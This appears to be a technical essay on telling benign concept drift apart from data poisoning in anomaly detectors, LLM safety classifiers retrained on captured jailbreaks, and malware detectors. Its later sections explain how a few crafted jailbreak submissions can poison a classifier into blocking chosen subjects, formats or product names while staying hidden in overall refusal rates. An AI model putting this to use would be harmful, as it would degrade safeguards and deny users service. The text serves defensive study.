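When a detector starts rejecting more benign inputs, operators usually suspect an ordinary change in the data, and they are often right. People install new software and change their habits, and a model trained before the change classifies the new behavior as abnormal. Many systems use a drift detector to detect such changes, then retrain on recent data. But a drift detector responds to changes regardless of their cause, so attack points can also trigger retraining.

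### New software and new habits

*METANOIA* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studied false alarms that no attacker caused, in detectors that record which programs on a computer start other programs, use files or make network connections. In one example, a detector has learned that the Firefox browser connects to a certain address and reads two configuration files. Later Firefox connects to another address, reads a certificate database, and writes and runs a new file. This activity is harmless, but the detector raises an alarm because it never saw such behavior in training.

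Ying and colleagues used six sets of recordings from attack exercises that DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran in 2018 and 2019. They tested an existing detector, KAIROS, on one set. KAIROS looks for behavior that is both hard to predict and rare compared with a few reference days. With 3 to 5 April as the reference days, it raised one false alarm in about 175 benign 15-minute periods. With 2 to 4 April, which left out the day just before the test began, it raised 95. The false positive rate rose from under 1% to 54% even though no attacker had touched the reference data.

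METANOIA, their own detector, keeps retraining as new data arrives. It also replays unusual but benign past behavior so that the model doesn't forget it, and examines whole chains of events before raising an alarm. The full system averaged 6.7 false alarms per data set, or about 1% of all periods, while a version that only retrained averaged 340. KAIROS averaged 7.3 false alarms in the same comparison, so METANOIA's advantage came mostly from catching more attacks.

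METANOIA still raises false alarms when a user moves to a new working environment, but according to Ying and colleagues, these stop once the environment is stable. Poisoning can keep causing false alarms, so if they continue long after a known change, they are a weak sign of another problem.

METANOIA also tries to avoid learning from attackers by tracking where activity comes from. Every network connection starts with a suspicion score of 1, and every program and file with a score of 0. Suspicion passes from one to the next and shrinks by 5% at each step. Only unusual behavior with a score below 0.5 enters the store of benign behavior that METANOIA replays. In five of the six data sets, nothing from the attacks entered this store. In the sixth, where the logs did not record process creation, 12 of 1,504 entries came from the attack.

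These attackers were not trying to poison the detector, however. An attacker who was trying to do so could pass data through a chain of 14 programs and files, which would bring its score just below 0.5. METANOIA's model also trains on all the activity in the current period, including activity that the store excludes.

### What a drift alarm measures

The Drift Detection Method, a widely used drift detector from 2004, monitors how often a model is wrong. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, assume that the system learns the correct answer after each input. If the model has got a share p of the first i inputs wrong, the standard deviation of this error rate is

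s = √(p(1 − p) / i).

The method stores p_min and s_min, the values of p and s when p + s was lowest. It gives a warning when p + s reaches p_min + 2s_min and signals drift when p + s reaches p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose a model has made 100 errors in 10,000 inputs, and p + s is at its lowest. The error rate is 1% and its standard deviation is about 0.1%, so the method gives a warning when p + s reaches about 1.2% and signals drift at about 1.3%. If the model then starts getting 5% of new inputs wrong, the warning comes after about 250 more inputs and the drift signal after about 500.

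The formula uses only the number of inputs and the number of errors, so twenty-five errors have the same effect whether they come from a software update, a worn sensor or an attacker. The method also counts false positives and missed attacks together, so it may not detect a rise in one if the other falls.

After signalling drift, the method trains a new model using only the inputs since the warning. This works well when the change is not caused by an attack. On one artificial data set with a sudden change, it cut a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on all past data got 18.7% of the last day's price changes wrong, compared with 10.4% for one trained on the data the method selected. The method raised no alarm on census data collected at a single point in time.

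The short training period also helps an attacker. Suppose the next 20 inputs in the example are all attack points that the model gets wrong. The tenth triggers the warning and the twentieth signals drift. The new model then learns from 11 inputs, all of them the attacker's, although the attacker has supplied only 0.2% of the stream. A sensible operator would wait for more data, perhaps 1,000 inputs, but the attacker would then have to poison only those 1,000, because the 10,000 earlier inputs would no longer dilute the attack.

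A centroid detector has the same problem if its operator responds to drift by shortening the training window. Cutting the window from 10,000 points to 1,000 makes each attack point ten times as effective.

An attacker may not need wrong labels to cause a drift alarm. Sending harmless but unusual requests is enough if the detector rejects them and analysts correctly record the rejections as false positives. The flooding attack that Marteau described could lead to retraining in this way.

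The method can also miss a small, lasting change. If the error rate in the example rises from 1% to 1.2% and stays there, the average never reaches the drift level of 1.3%. On a network with a million benign events a day, this could add 2,000 false alarms daily without triggering a drift signal.

### Scattered attack points and false concepts

In one of the two kinds of poisoning that Korycki and Krawczyk distinguish, an attacker scatters individual bad points through a data stream, for example real inputs with the wrong labels. These points don't usually cause a false drift alarm, but when the data really changes, they make the model adapt too little or too much. Noise filters can remove some of them if they are rare.

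An attacker who knows the data well can instead create a false concept, a group of attack points that fit together like a real new pattern. Outlier filters miss these points because each has similar points around it. If the attacker injects a false concept while the real data is stable, the drift detector raises an alarm and the system trains on the attack points. The new model then makes more errors on real inputs, which can cause another alarm and more retraining. If the attack has stopped by then, the next model learns from clean data and most of the damage disappears, but while the attack continues, each new model learns from more attack points.

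Even when experts recognise a false concept as an attack, identifying it can take time they needed for real changes. Many systems have people label only the inputs that seem most informative, and these will include attack points that look like a new pattern.

Korycki and Krawczyk compared the two kinds of attack on 12 data streams, six artificial and six real, with one million to almost ten million inputs each. In one set of tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the inputs a wrong label. In the other, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 inputs each, for a total of at most 25,000 inputs, or about 2.5% of the shortest stream. They paired five common drift detectors with the same type of decision tree and measured how often the tree was right.

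The false concepts did more harm than the wrong labels, with far fewer points. At 5% or 10% wrong labels, all five detectors still gave acceptable results, but at higher rates many trees came close to random guessing. Enough false concepts made the tree do worse than random guessing, whichever detector it was paired with.

### Drift detectors that resist poisoning

Korycki and Krawczyk also built a drift detector meant to follow real changes and ignore attacks. It uses a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct recent data, and tracks the trend in the network's reconstruction errors from one batch to the next. It signals drift when the earlier trend no longer helps predict the new one. To protect the network from poisoning, they limited how far extreme points can change its weights and added switches that turn off the parts of an input that look like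 noise.

The decision tree was more accurate with this detector than with any of the other five, and its accuracy never fell sharply, even when 25% of the labels were wrong. Limiting extreme points helped more against scattered attack points, and the switches helped more against false concepts. Without either protection, the new detector was only slightly better than the existing ones.

The size of the new detector's advantage is harder to determine. Korycki and Krawczyk's formula for robustness gives the share of accuracy lost, but they rank higher scores as better, which suggests that the reported scores are actually the share of accuracy kept. On a stream of network intrusion data with false concepts, the new detector scored 0.76 and the others scored between 0.35 and 0.47.

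*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) presents a drift detector for security data that groups similar inputs into classes and measures how far new inputs lie from the centre of each class. Kuppa and Le-Khac tested it on network traffic and on a mixture of ordinary websites and domains that attackers had used to control malware. The detector stayed stable when attack points made up 20% of the test data in each class, while the accuracy of earlier methods fell steeply.

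Both detectors depend on attack points differing measurably from real data. Korycki and Krawczyk used standard data generators to create the false concepts in their tests and did not adapt them to the new detector. An attacker might instead send exactly the data that a real change would produce, and no program could then distinguish the attack from the change using the stream alone. That would require outside information, such as who sent the data or whether the operator has just installed new software.

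### Evasion, and drift without an alarm

*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* studies drift caused by evasion rather than poisoning. The attacker sends test inputs to a deployed classifier to learn where its boundary lies, then designs malicious inputs that get past it. Because only the malicious data changes, this drift leads to missed attacks, not false positives.

Evasion can turn into poisoning when the operator retrains. If attackers imitate benign inputs closely enough, the new training data contains nearly identical points with opposite labels. A classifier that learns to catch these attacks will also reject some benign inputs. The paper therefore suggests making evasion slightly easier if that keeps attacks distinguishable from normal data, so that the system can still detect them and recover.

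A lack of drift alarms doesn't prove that the data is clean. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, showed that many common detectors miss some kinds of drift however much data they have. These detectors compare the data in two time windows. If each window covers one week and the data repeats weekly, both windows always contain the same mixture, so the detector finds no difference.

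Hinder and colleagues built a repeating stream of 1,000 points and tested it 500 times. A detector with two sliding windows of 100 points found no significant change in the great majority of runs. A detector that compared the stream with a fixed set of 150 early points reliably detected the change. Combining detectors with different windows therefore leaves an attacker fewer patterns that would go undetected.

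Operators can also use this blind spot on purpose. When Hinder and colleagues looked for leaks in a water network, a detector with one-day windows kept flagging weekends as changes, while one with one-week windows mainly flagged the leak.

A drift detector that compares two sliding windows can miss steady poisoning once it is under way. If an attacker starts to supply 5% of a stream, the detector may flag the change at first. Once both windows contain 5% attack points, it detects no further difference, although the attack continues.

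### One alarm in 24

In *Online AutoML*, Nwokoye, El-Khatib and Yang (2026) checked whether drift alarms coincide with poisoned data. They trained five types of classifier on traffic from internet-connected devices and poisoned the training data either by changing labels at random or by adding random noise of up to 10% of each feature's range. To detect drift, they used a variant of the Drift Detection Method that measures the distance between errors.

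In one case, Nwokoye and colleagues added noise to 40% of the training data, and the detector raised 24 drift alarms, only one of which coincided with a poisoned sample. When they changed labels instead, no alarm coincided with one. They conclude that a drift alarm is not proof of poisoning.

The overlap figures are weak evidence for this. If 24 alarms fell at random on a stream with 40% of its samples poisoned, about ten would coincide with poisoned samples. In another test the attacker changed the label of every training sample, so every alarm on that data should have coincided with a poisoned sample. Several models raised ten alarms in this test, yet the reported overlap was zero. The alarms probably came from a different part of the data, or the count included only some of the poisoned samples.

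Without any poisoning, three of the five classifiers raised 13 alarms each. All three had an accuracy of 94.2% and a precision of 88.8%, which is what a model scores if it gives every input the most common label. Every model with exactly these scores raised 13 alarms, whether or not its training data was poisoned, so these alarms seem to depend on when the rarer kinds of traffic appeared in the stream.

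The attacks were also crude. Nwokoye and colleagues chose the poisoned samples at random and report results mainly for poisoning rates of 40% and 100%, far higher than in most of the attacks on anomaly detectors. Their results don't show how often a small, carefully planned attack would cause a drift alarm.

### Testing the old model against the new one

To help distinguish drift from poisoning, an operator can compare the model from before the last retraining with the model from after it. The operator tests both models on trusted benign data from before the trouble started and on recent inputs that someone has verified as benign. In the simplest cases, drift makes the old model reject the recent data, while poisoning makes the new model reject the older data. This is an inference from how the detectors work, not an experimental result.

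The detector of web request lengths from the start shows how the comparison works. Its old model accepts 300 to 700 characters, and benign requests have between 350 and 650. The new model accepts 450 to 850 if it has followed a real increase of 150 characters, and 150 to 550 if an attacker has moved it down by the same amount. In a third case, requests become longer and the attacker sends enough short ones to keep the centre where it was. By Kloft and Laskov's formula, the attacker needs about 43% of the training data in either of the last two cases. The false positive rates would be:

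| Model and test data | Drift only | Poisoning only | Drift and poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, trusted old data | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Old model, recent benign data | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| New model, trusted old data | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| New model, recent benign data | 0% | 33% | 33% |

A high rate for the old model on trusted old data suggests that the model was already faulty, in which case the comparison can't be trusted. A high rate for the old model on recent benign data suggests that benign inputs have changed.

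If the new model rejects trusted old data, it has moved away from what used to be normal. This points to poisoning only if the old model still accepts recent benign data, because a centroid detector that has correctly adapted to a real change also rejects some old data (see the "drift only" column). A detector that can add new regions while keeping the old ones would avoid this ambiguity.

A high rate for the new model on recent benign data means retraining has failed, possibly because of poisoning or too little training data. If all four rates are low, the extra alarms may come from junk inputs, or the change may be too small for the test to detect.

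The closest published work to this comparison is on ordinary drift. In *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion*, Fernández-Barrios, Pastor-López and colleagues (2026) argue that a drift alarm shows only that the data has changed, and that the operator must still check whether the new model is better than the old one. In tests on three network traffic datasets, they found that the result of this check depends on how the new model was built.

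A new model looked worse than it was when it had to scale data the way the old model did. With gradual drift, increasing the new model's training data from 512 to 2,000 examples per class raised its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on benign and attack traffic, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, mostly by reducing false positives. A new model that rejects too many benign inputs may therefore only need more data, so a fair comparison requires two models built the same way from similar amounts of data.

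Retraining usually did no harm when the drift was benign. In 13 replays of real traffic in its original order, Fernández-Barrios and colleagues found that always using the retrained model never did worse than keeping the original.

Verifying recent data takes a lot of work. A detector with a false positive rate of 0.1% rejects on average one in 1,000 benign inputs, and at 1% it rejects ten. The operator therefore needs roughly 1,000 verified inputs to tell these rates apart. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that analysts take eight hours to label 0.01% of a day's web data, a little over 100 samples. At that speed, 1,000 inputs would take about 80 hours. The sample must also include inputs that the detector rejected, or it will contain no false positives.

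### How an attacker can defeat the comparison

Slow poisoning can look like drift. Suppose the attacker moves the centre of the request detector down by ten characters a week, and the operator always compares the current model with last week's. After 15 weeks, the current model rejects 33% of recent benign requests and last week's model rejects 30%. Last week's model fails on recent data, which normally suggests drift, but here it fails only because it was already poisoned.

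Testing last week's model on trusted data from before the attack would reveal the problem, since the model rejects 30% of that data too. An operator can also keep the first model and compare every later one with it. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to choose stable features for detecting attacks in network traffic. Its method measures how much each feature changes from one step to the next and how far it has moved from its initial state, so that a feature changing slowly in one direction isn't mistaken for a stable one. But Michel, Khan and colleagues point out that legitimate behavior and attacks in network traffic both change over time. The longer an operator keeps the first model for comparison, the more ordinary drift will be included in the difference between it and the current model.

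When drift and poisoning happen together, the comparison can show that retraining has failed without showing why. In the table's last column, the new model is the same as the old one because the attack points cancelled out the real change. An unpoisoned detector with a very large training window would give nearly the same results soon after the change because it would not yet have adapted. The operator could wait to see whether the detector catches up, but if it is poisoned, it would keep rejecting benign requests in the meantime.

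The comparison also fails if the attacker has added points to the trusted reference set. If half of that set is short requests from the attacker, the poisoned model accepts all of them, and its measured false positive rate falls from 33% to about 17%. Some detectors make this easier by storing old examples and learning from them again at every update. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) warns that one corrupted example in such a store can affect every later version of the model.

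Checking recent inputs by hand may not keep attack points out either. An attack point can be a harmless request sent only to move the centre, and an analyst who reads it would correctly call it benign. To recognise the attack, the analyst would also have to know who sent the request and whether that sender had sent many like it.

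## Safety classifiers that learn from captured attacks, 2024 to 2026

Companies that offer language models often add a safety classifier, a second model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Attackers look for jailbreaks, requests worded to get past these safeguards, and the companies retrain their classifiers on the jailbreaks they catch. Because a safety classifier learns from examples labelled harmful and safe, it rejects a benign request for resembling the harmful examples, whereas a pure anomaly detector would reject it for being unusual. But outsiders still write part of the classifier's training data, as they did for the spam filters of the 2000s, and they can write examples that make it reject benign requests.

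### From one captured attack to a thousand examples

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) starts from the view that no defence stops every jailbreak, so developers should react quickly to new ones. The developer first finds a jailbreak that has succeeded, for example by reviewing the model's answers. A language model then writes many variations on it, keeping the style but changing the harmful goal. The developer trains the safety classifier on these variations together with harmless requests.

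Peng and colleagues tested this on six jailbreak strategies, generating 1,000 variations from one captured example of each. The best version of the method, which retrained the classifier Llama Guard 2, cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6%, and of modified attacks by 93.6%. Much of the improvement came from the variations. When the training set was filled with repeated copies of the captured examples instead, about 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 1.3% with the full set of variations.

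To measure false positives, Peng and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real requests to ChatGPT, filtered to remove inappropriate content. They set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate where it was before, and the refusal rate on WildChat rose only slightly. But the classifier had also trained on WildChat requests, which they think partly explains the good result. A low refusal rate on WildChat is therefore weak evidence about kinds of request that are rare there.

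Expansion multiplies poison as well as real attacks. If a developer captures six jailbreaks and expands each into 1,000 examples, an attacker who wrote one of the six has supplied a sixth of the harmful examples. If the developer adds an equal number of safe examples, that one text accounts for 8.3% of the training data. Expansion doesn't raise the attacker's share, since it multiplies every capture equally, but the share is large because the method works with so few captures. Peng and colleagues warned that attackers who knew how a developer responded might design attacks to exploit it, and called for more research.

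### Anthropic's plans and tests

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4, including classifiers that initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic trained them on synthetic examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly permitted uses. It looks for new jailbreaks by monitoring traffic, hiring firms that watch public forums and black markets, and paying people who report them. When it finds one, it plans to strengthen the classifiers within days to weeks, and may do so by expanding the captured attack. Anthropic knows who the paid reporters are because they must apply to join the programme, but it knows much less about people who post jailbreaks on forums.

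Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) reports a test on about 16,000 prompts from people who had tried to break an earlier classifier. Anthropic expanded the attacks from the first half of the period and retrained the classifier on them. The success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, though deploying it could take days longer.

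Although nobody had poisoned the data, the false positive rate on a set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, probably because the classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless advanced biology to the training data would fix this. If a retrained classifier rejects more questions in one subject, its operator may therefore suspect an ordinary side effect even when the cause is poisoning.

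These 2025 documents describe a plan and a test, but do not show how often Anthropic has trained its live classifiers on expanded attacks. Anthropic says the classifiers on a later model, Claude Fable 5, may also change in response to feedback and how they behave in real use.

### What eighteen texts did

In June 2026, Huang, Chang and colleagues showed in *Rapid Poison* that an attacker could poison this kind of pipeline with a small number of captured texts. They used Google's Gemini models to expand 900 captured attacks, 300 from each of three strategies, into 3,000 harmful examples. They then added 3,000 harmless requests from WildChat and retrained Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta, on all 6,000 examples.

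The attacker wrote 18 of the 900 captured texts. Each text produced 3.3 training examples on average, so the attacker supplied about 60 examples, or 1% of the training data. This is an upper limit, because the manipulation didn't succeed every time.

Checking that each submission is a real jailbreak would not have stopped the attack, because a language model classified 97% of the poisoned texts as harmful, compared with 90% of ordinary captured attacks. The expansion step generated harmless questions from the poisoned texts, and the pipeline labelled these questions unsafe because they derived from a captured attack.

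In one set of tests, the attacker tried to get the classifier to reject every question in a certain format. The attacker's examples came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. Huang and colleagues then tested the classifier on other MMLU questions and on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that the attacker had not used. JSON, HTML and YAML are standard formats for data or web pages. The false positive rates were:

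| Format the attacker targeted | MMLU, same format | GPQA, same format | MMLU, worst-affected other format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 90.5% | 85.3% | 2.0% |
| Multiple choice | 100% | 100% | 23.2% |
| JSON | 100% | 98.2% | 7.7% |
| HTML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |
| YAML | 100% | 100% | 0.3% |

Without poisoning, the classifier rejected almost none of these questions in any format. The GPQA results suggest that the poisoned classifier had learned to reject the format, whatever the question was about.

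The attacker could also target a subject. With 1% poisoning, the classifier rejected 98% of harmless questions on professional law, 96% on econometrics, 75% on international law, 73% on machine learning and 47% on high school biology. On average, it rejected 77.8% of harmless questions on targeted subjects and 4.7% on others. Targeting econometrics also affected related subjects such as machine learning. When the target was a product name, the classifier rejected 98% of harmless questions that mentioned ChatGPT, but only 19% of those that mentioned its competitor Claude.

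### Why a harmless feature comes to look dangerous

The classifier had learned to associate a harmless feature with the unsafe label, just as the poisoned spam filters had learned to associate ordinary words with spam. Rare features are again the easiest to exploit. If a product's name appears in 60 unsafe training examples and three safe ones, 95% of the examples that contain it are unsafe. With 300 safe examples, the share would be 17%.

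Huang and colleagues attribute their Llama Guard results to shortcut learning, in which a model may rely on an easy feature that predicts the label and ignore the meaning of the request. The effect is narrowest when the poisoned examples differ from the safe ones only in that feature. When the attacker's questions did not resemble the safe examples, the classifier rejected nearly all questions about ChatGPT but also 48% of those about Claude.

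An attacker who controls 1% of the data can move the centre of Kloft and Laskov's detector by at most about 0.01 radii, because every benign point pulls it back. In a safety classifier, only benign examples that contain the targeted feature directly counteract the poison, and there may be almost none if the feature is rare in the safe data.

### General requests

Ordinary requests should be harder to block because the safe training data contains many of them. Huang and colleagues tested this on four collections of harmless requests. With 5% poisoning, which takes about 90 captured texts instead of 18, the classifier rejected 39% to 50% of the requests, compared with 0.8% to 3.2% for an unpoisoned classifier.

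The study's introduction gives a higher figure, up to 88% of general requests with only 1% poisoning. The range of 39% to 50% came from five times as much poison, so both figures can be correct only if more poison did less damage. In an earlier workshop version, Huang and colleagues also tested poisoning fractions of 10%, 12.5% and 16.7%, so the 88% probably comes from one of these. The 39% to 50% range is more reliable because it comes with a definite poisoning fraction and a comparison with the clean classifier.

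An attack on general requests can do harm even if the developer detects it before release. No company would knowingly deploy a classifier that rejects 40% of harmless requests. But if the developer discards the new version, it loses the protection against the new jailbreaks. If it raises the threshold instead, more jailbreaks will get through, as Huang and colleagues point out.

### Why a narrow effect is hard to see

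A targeted attack has much less effect on the overall figures. If the classifier starts to reject 98% of requests on a subject that makes up 0.5% of traffic, the overall rejection rate rises by only about half a percentage point. A test on general requests may not detect the attack. When Huang and colleagues targeted programming, the poisoned classifier rejected 100% of harmless programming tasks and none of the WildChat requests.

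An operator's chance of noticing a half-point rise in refusals depends on the usual rate. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that an earlier system of this kind refused 0.38% of production traffic. Half a point more would bring that to about 0.87%, and an operator who tracked the rate closely would notice that it had more than doubled. But if the subject made up only 0.05% of traffic, the rate would rise to 0.43%, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. A drift alarm based on the overall error rate could miss it too.

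Adjusting the threshold can hide even the larger rise. Suppose the operator always resets the threshold so that the classifier rejects 1% of harmless requests. The poisoned subject accounts for 0.49 percentage points of this, so the operator has to raise the threshold until the classifier rejects only about 0.51% of other harmless requests. The overall rate is still 1%, but the classifier rejects nearly every question on the poisoned subject and probably misses more attacks.

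Operators should therefore measure false positives separately for each subject, format and frequently mentioned name. A few questions per group are enough because the effect within a targeted group is so large. For example, an operator could store ten harmless questions on each of 1,000 subjects as a trusted reference set, and investigate any subject in which a new classifier rejects three or more. This would catch a subject with a 98% false positive rate practically every time, and one with a 47% rate about 92% of the time. If the normal rate were 0.38% in every subject, the chance of any false alarm among the 1,000 subjects would be below 1%. The operator wouldn't need to label new traffic, because the stored questions are already known to be harmless.

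But normal rates differ between subjects. Anthropic measured a rate of 17.9% on difficult biology questions before retraining, and a healthy classifier with that rate would fail this test about a quarter of the time. The operator should therefore give the old and new classifiers the same questions and look for large changes. Anthropic's biology test made this kind of comparison and found an increase of 3.6 points, which is much smaller than the increases in Huang and colleagues' tests.

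The operator also has to think of the right groups in advance. An attacker can choose a small company's name or an unusual combination of subject and format that no stored question covers. Tracking rejections in live traffic would cover more groups, but rejections could also rise because real attacks have increased. Complaints can help too, because someone whose question a classifier blocks usually sees the refusal, whereas a customer may never learn that a spam filter has discarded a bid. Anthropic planned to collect users' reports of false positives, and sorting them by subject could reveal a pattern that the overall rate doesn't show.

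### Defences for the training pipeline

Huang and colleagues tried using a language model to screen the captured texts for signs of manipulation before expanding them. The screen missed 10.3% of the poisoned texts and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, about two of the attacker's 18 texts would get through, and the attacker would have to submit about 175 to get 18 through. Some kinds of poison were harder to detect. The screen missed 24.1% of the texts aimed at programming tasks, so an attacker would need only about 75 submissions to get 18 of those through.

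The screening model also tried to remove the manipulation and keep the rest of the text, but this worked badly. It deleted everything in 35% of the poisoned texts it detected and left traces of the manipulation in 56%. Discarding every flagged text is simpler, but it also throws away a few real attacks that the classifier could have learned from.

Another defence is to replace the model that expands the attacks with one trained to resist this kind of manipulation. When Huang and colleagues used Meta SecAlign, a 70-billion-parameter model of this type, the attack failed completely, and the false positive rate for professional law fell from 98% to 0%. But they tested only one subject, with attack texts that had not been adapted to the new model. Other researchers have broken SecAlign and similar defences with adaptive attacks, so Huang and colleagues expect that a determined attacker could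 do better.

They also suspect that a specialised model would write less useful variations than the most capable general models. Peng and colleagues' results suggest that this loss of usefulness might be acceptable. Their main tests used an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the expansion model, and replacing the weakest expansion model with the strongest reduced successful attacks by only about 40%. Nobody has yet shown that SecAlign's variations train an equally good classifier.

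Protecting the expansion step would have prevented most of the damage in these experiments. When the attacker altered the captured texts without manipulating the expansion model, 1% poisoning made the classifier reject only 6% to 9.5% of harmless questions about the targeted product, though that rate is still far too high for normal use.

A developer could also check the expanded examples before training. The poisoned ones are harmless questions with an unsafe label, so a model that judges each example on its content should recognise many of them. Huang and colleagues discuss this filtering but did not test it, and they warn that it could remove the variety that makes the expansion useful. Their figures support this concern. The model that checked the captured texts judged 10% of the ordinary ones harmless, sometimes because the attacker had disguised the request well. A filter that deleted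 such examples would remove some of the jailbreaks the classifier most needs to learn.

Adding safe data might help if it covers the subject the attacker has chosen. Anthropic proposed this for biology. By the simple count above, 600 harmless law questions would outnumber 60 poisoned ones by ten to one. But the developer must first know which subject the attacker has chosen. Adding general requests is less promising, because Huang and colleagues' attack on general requests worked even though half of the training data was safe requests from the same source.

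### Harmless programs that detectors learned to flag

Malware detectors also learn from labels that outsiders can influence. Many developers take their labels from antivirus products, or from VirusTotal, which scans each file with more than 70 of them. In *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (September 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues tested whether an attacker could use these labels to make detectors flag a particular harmless program. The attacker slightly alters copies of the program so that antivirus products mistake them for malware. A detector trained on these copies learns to flag the unaltered original.

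Yang and colleagues tested this with 30 harmless programs and eight detectors, using a training set of about 169,000 files. When the labels came from Microsoft Defender, the detectors flagged an average of 75% of the original programs with five altered copies of each, and 97% with 100 copies of each. When the labels combined the verdicts of 13 antivirus products, the figures were 58% and 88%.

In a separate test, Yang and colleagues targeted a single harmless program, the main scanning program of Kaspersky's antivirus software. With 100 altered copies, all eight detectors flagged the program as malware. In 2015, the former employees had accused Kaspersky of using a similar method itself.

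The detectors' average F1 score on clean test data fell by at most 0.15 percentage points, even though the attack also taught them to accept 30 pieces of malware. The test data contained about 24,000 harmless programs, so flagging all 30 harmless targets would raise the false positive rate by only about 0.12 points. Testing by subject would not reveal this attack, but a software company could check its own programs against each new version of a detector. Yang and colleagues also tried six defences against poisoning. Even with the most effective one, the attack succeeded 82% of the time, counting both the harmless programs and the malware.

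Yang and colleagues also submitted 30 altered harmless programs to VirusTotal. The average number of antivirus products that flagged each program rose from zero to about 26. Developers commonly treat a file as malware if about ten or more products flag it, so the attack would have produced false labels on a real service. But the researchers added the poisoned files to the detectors' training data themselves, so they did not test how many such files a developer would collect from VirusTotal.
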